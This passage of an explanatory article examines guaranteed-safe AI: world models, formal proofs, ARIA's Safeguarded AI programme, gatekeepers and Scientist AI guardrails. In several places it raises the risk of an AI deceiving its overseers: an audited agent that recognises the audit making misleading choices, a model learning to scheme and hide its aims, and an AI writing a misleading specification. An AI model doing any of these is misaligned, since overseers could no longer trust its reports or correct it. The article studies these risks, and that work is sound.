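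Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered similar doubts under the post by Dalrymple and colleagues on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that a model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. Similarly, one might prove that an AI system will never tamper with a particular sensor.

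This reply works best for narrow specifications. To prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens, engineers only need to model the machine. But the list won't include a newly designed virus, and proving that every accepted sequence is harmless would again require a model of the body.

Engineers who already use formal proofs face the same limit. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, they used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing computer. The proofs did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or the ground. If half of all Mars missions failed and software caused a fifth of the failures, flawless software would still leave 40% of missions failing.

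Dalrymple and colleagues also answer their critics by noting that many scenarios in which people lose control of AI involve a system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If such a system is possible, they argue, then so is a sufficiently accurate world model. But that model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. The AI system's task would also be easier than a verifier's, because the system needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the verifier has to bound the results of every plan the system might propose.

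### Proofs about a model that is expensive to run

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that anyone could prove much about a model's predictions, even if the model were accurate. The commenter argued that if a detailed simulation takes too much computation to run on many inputs, proving something about all inputs will be harder still.

The commenter was more confident that people could not build a readable model that predicts well enough, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Suppose an AI system writes software. If the world model can't distinguish safe code from code with an unknown security hole, a cautious verifier must reject both, so no code ever runs. Making the model more conservative doesn't help, because it would still lack the knowledge to tell the two apart. Supplying that knowledge may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself has.

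Skalse agreed that the proofs would be hard but disagreed that they would be unworkable, since engineers already verify some software that runs in complex settings. A proof can also avoid simulation. If a relief valve caps the pressure in a pump, an engineer can prove, without simulating the water, that the pressure never exceeds the cap.

A verifier can generally save computing time by accepting less accuracy. Dalrymple, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, argues that a verifier can find a valid probability bound in finite time even for a model with uncountably many states, although the bound may be loose. Suppose a pump's daily failure probability rises steadily with its load, from 0 to 2%, and every load is equally likely, so the true average is 1%. A verifier that assumes the worst load gets an upper bound of 2%. Dividing the loads into ten equal ranges and assuming the worst load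 within each lowers the bound to 1.1%, and using a hundred ranges lowers it to 1.01%.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of quantities. Ten quantities, each divided into ten ranges, have ten billion combinations. Dalrymple does not expect existing methods to scale well and thinks that powerful AI will have to guide the search. People would still need to trust the model that the proof is about, but not the AI's reasoning, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof no matter how the AI found it.

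### Stronger opponents require more accurate models

How accurate a model has to be also depends on who is trying to defeat the system. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. For example, reading one row of a memory chip rapidly and repeatedly can change bits in a neighbouring row without any program writing to it. A proof that assumes memory is reliable may be adequate against ordinary mistakes but not against an attacker who can exploit this effect.

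Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, propose building secure systems from simple parts, such as sensors and memory devices, with proofs that extend down to their physics. A part would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. This would stop more attackers, but a more detailed physical model makes the proof harder, and the designers still have to decide which attacks to include. They can base that decision on known methods if the opponent is a thief or a hostile state, but they have much less evidence if it is an AI system that may discover new physical attacks.

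Someone also has to confirm that the proof applies to the machine in use. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let rival countries or companies verify one another's AI systems without much trust, and they note that verification made some nuclear treaties possible. But a proof can't show whether a chip matches its design or whether a company is running the verified version of its software. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests adapting existing work on cryptographic proofs and supply-chain security. Physical inspections would probably still be necessary.

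### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA set out to try the framework in practice. It has budgeted £59 million for Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, which funds 22 projects on theory, including Staton's work on probability and Kosoy's on learning.

The 2024 thesis proposed a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would let another AI system act only within agreed limits. Experts would use AI to help build an auditable mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, search for proofs that bound the probability of harm, and train controllers that are easy to verify. ARIA aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

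An update to that thesis also accepted some weaker guarantees. For systems trained against attacks, it allowed risk estimates that are certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit. Such an estimate, like one from importance sampling, can be badly wrong when the operator has to make a decision. Dalrymple and colleagues place the weakest kind of guarantee that the thesis accepted just below what they consider a strong one.

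Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would encourage international cooperation. In a simple game-theoretic model with illustrative numbers, he assumed that people expected safe AI of this kind to need 30 years of research and to deliver 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In that case, rival powers would not want to cooperate. If a demonstration changed these expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperation would become a rational choice.

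ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but it cancelled the competition for this funding in 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

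In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The plan still includes checking observations against the model at run time. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

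The revision is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers are feasible, because ARIA did not build one and find that it failed. ARIA's stated reasons were faster AI progress and poorer prospects for international agreement, and neither implies that world models of physical systems can't work. But ARIA also cancelled the planned work on building such models with AI and training controllers against them, so the programme, which ends in 2027, is now less likely to show that this approach can work.

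Starting with software also avoids much of the modelling problem, because a programming language, unlike a city, has exact rules. Ammann cites an earlier programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The result supports the plan for a firewall, although the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software. But it is little evidence that anyone can build an accurate probabilistic model of a helicopter's surroundings.

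ARIA says it is starting there because of urgency and faster feedback, and it still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that verification may have to establish consistency rather than correctness. That is a much weaker standard, since the pump program with a constant failure rate is consistent but still wrong about a pump that wears out.

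The new plan also depends on how AI systems behave. Ammann asks whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject a false proof from an untrustworthy AI system, but people still have to notice if the system writes a misleading model or specification.

### Neural world models

One alternative to a probabilistic program is a *neural world model*, a network trained to predict what happens next, for example in video or sensor data. It can learn from far more data than people could turn into rules, but nobody can read its assumptions, which puts it at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

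Skalse still sees an advantage in checking an AI system against such a model, because the number of possible policies grows much faster than the complexity of the environment. Describing an environment with ten states and two actions completely takes 180 numbers, and there are 1,024 policies that assign one action to each state. With 100 states, the description takes 19,800 numbers, but there are about 10^30 such policies. In his example of a chess-playing AI, he would also shut the system down, or switch it to a safe mode, as soon as one of the world model's predictions proved false, though that may be too late if the failure is irreversible.

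An auditor can test a neural model's predictions but can't inspect the reasons for them. The usual estimate of uncertainty comes from disagreement within an ensemble, which misses any error that all its members share. It may also be unclear what a prediction means for safety. For example, a predicted video frame doesn't show whether someone outside the picture is hurt. The LessWrong commenter thought that most of the work lay in finding out whether a model's predictions involve harm. Skalse suggested training a network to predict the quantities in the definition of harm directly, but he acknowledged that people might not trust that network very much.

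### Models extracted from capable agents

An auditor might instead recover a world model from the AI system being audited. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of its environment. They also showed how to extract that model from the agent's choices.

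Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a valve opens on command. She asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts, getting more than k openings or getting at most k. A competent agent prefers "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is large enough. If it switches at about 80, the valve opens about 80% of the time. Longer series of attempts give more accurate estimates.

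The theorem supports Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that a highly capable AI system implies an accurate world model. However, it applies to environments the agent can fully observe, with finitely many states and fixed rules. The auditor gets a table of probabilities that does not explain why the valve sticks, and for a realistic environment the table would be enormous.

The method gives a numerical limit on the error, which a single neural network's prediction lacks. But the limit depends on how reliably the agent achieves its goals, which the auditor would have to establish by testing. An agent that recognised the audit could also make misleading choices, and the limit would then no longer apply.

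### Scientist AI

In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) proposed basing quantitative guarantees on Bayesian posteriors. He and his colleagues developed this approach into *Scientist AI*, a design published in 2025. The system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One component would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer. The system could then serve as a guardrail for another AI system.

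Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network could learn to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability. More training should bring the network closer to the true posterior, and repeated sampling could help estimate its remaining error. But sampling easily misses unlikely theories. For example, a guardrail with a 99% guarantee had to keep one of the four pump theories whose posterior probability was only 0.46%. A sample of a hundred theories would miss it 63% of the time.

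Scientist AI could be easier to audit than a neural simulator, because its theories might be readable causal models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that software can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. Such theories would be easier to read but could still be false. The network that assigns probabilities to the theories would also remain opaque, so an auditor might understand every theory without knowing whether the system had weighted them correctly.

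Researchers disagree about how much the Bayesian part would add. The LessWrong commenter expected an ordinary ensemble of neural networks to provide most of the benefit, since a Bayesian method with the same prior would probably learn the same false patterns. In the fuller copy of the discussion of his paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, Skalse agreed that a very large ensemble should behave similarly. He thought a Bayesian method might need less computation, allow stronger theorems, handle very unlikely events better, or have a prior that people could read and change, but he conceded that these benefits were speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm. Feng and colleagues successfully attacked Bayesian image classifiers, which gives some reason for caution.

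The commenter also asked how a system that must guard against the worst predictions of a million theories could ever approve an action. Skalse replied that theories can disagree about details and still agree about what matters. Someone who picks a random building can't guess its floor plan but can be nearly certain that it has a door. This helps if the remaining theories agree that an action is safe, but they did not agree that the pump's untried loads were safe.

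They also disagreed about whether a system can predict the world well without becoming an agent. Skalse thought a model was unlikely to learn to scheme (hide its aims from its overseers) unless developers trained it on tasks that require pursuing goals or to imitate something that might scheme, such as a person. The commenter doubted that prediction could be separated from agency in practice, because reasoning well about the world also involves choosing what to investigate and how. If the commenter is right, developers would need evidence that the guardrail itself is trustworthy before relying on its probabilities.

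Even a trustworthy Scientist AI could be wrong if none of its theories were true. AISI lists a version of this problem among its open questions.
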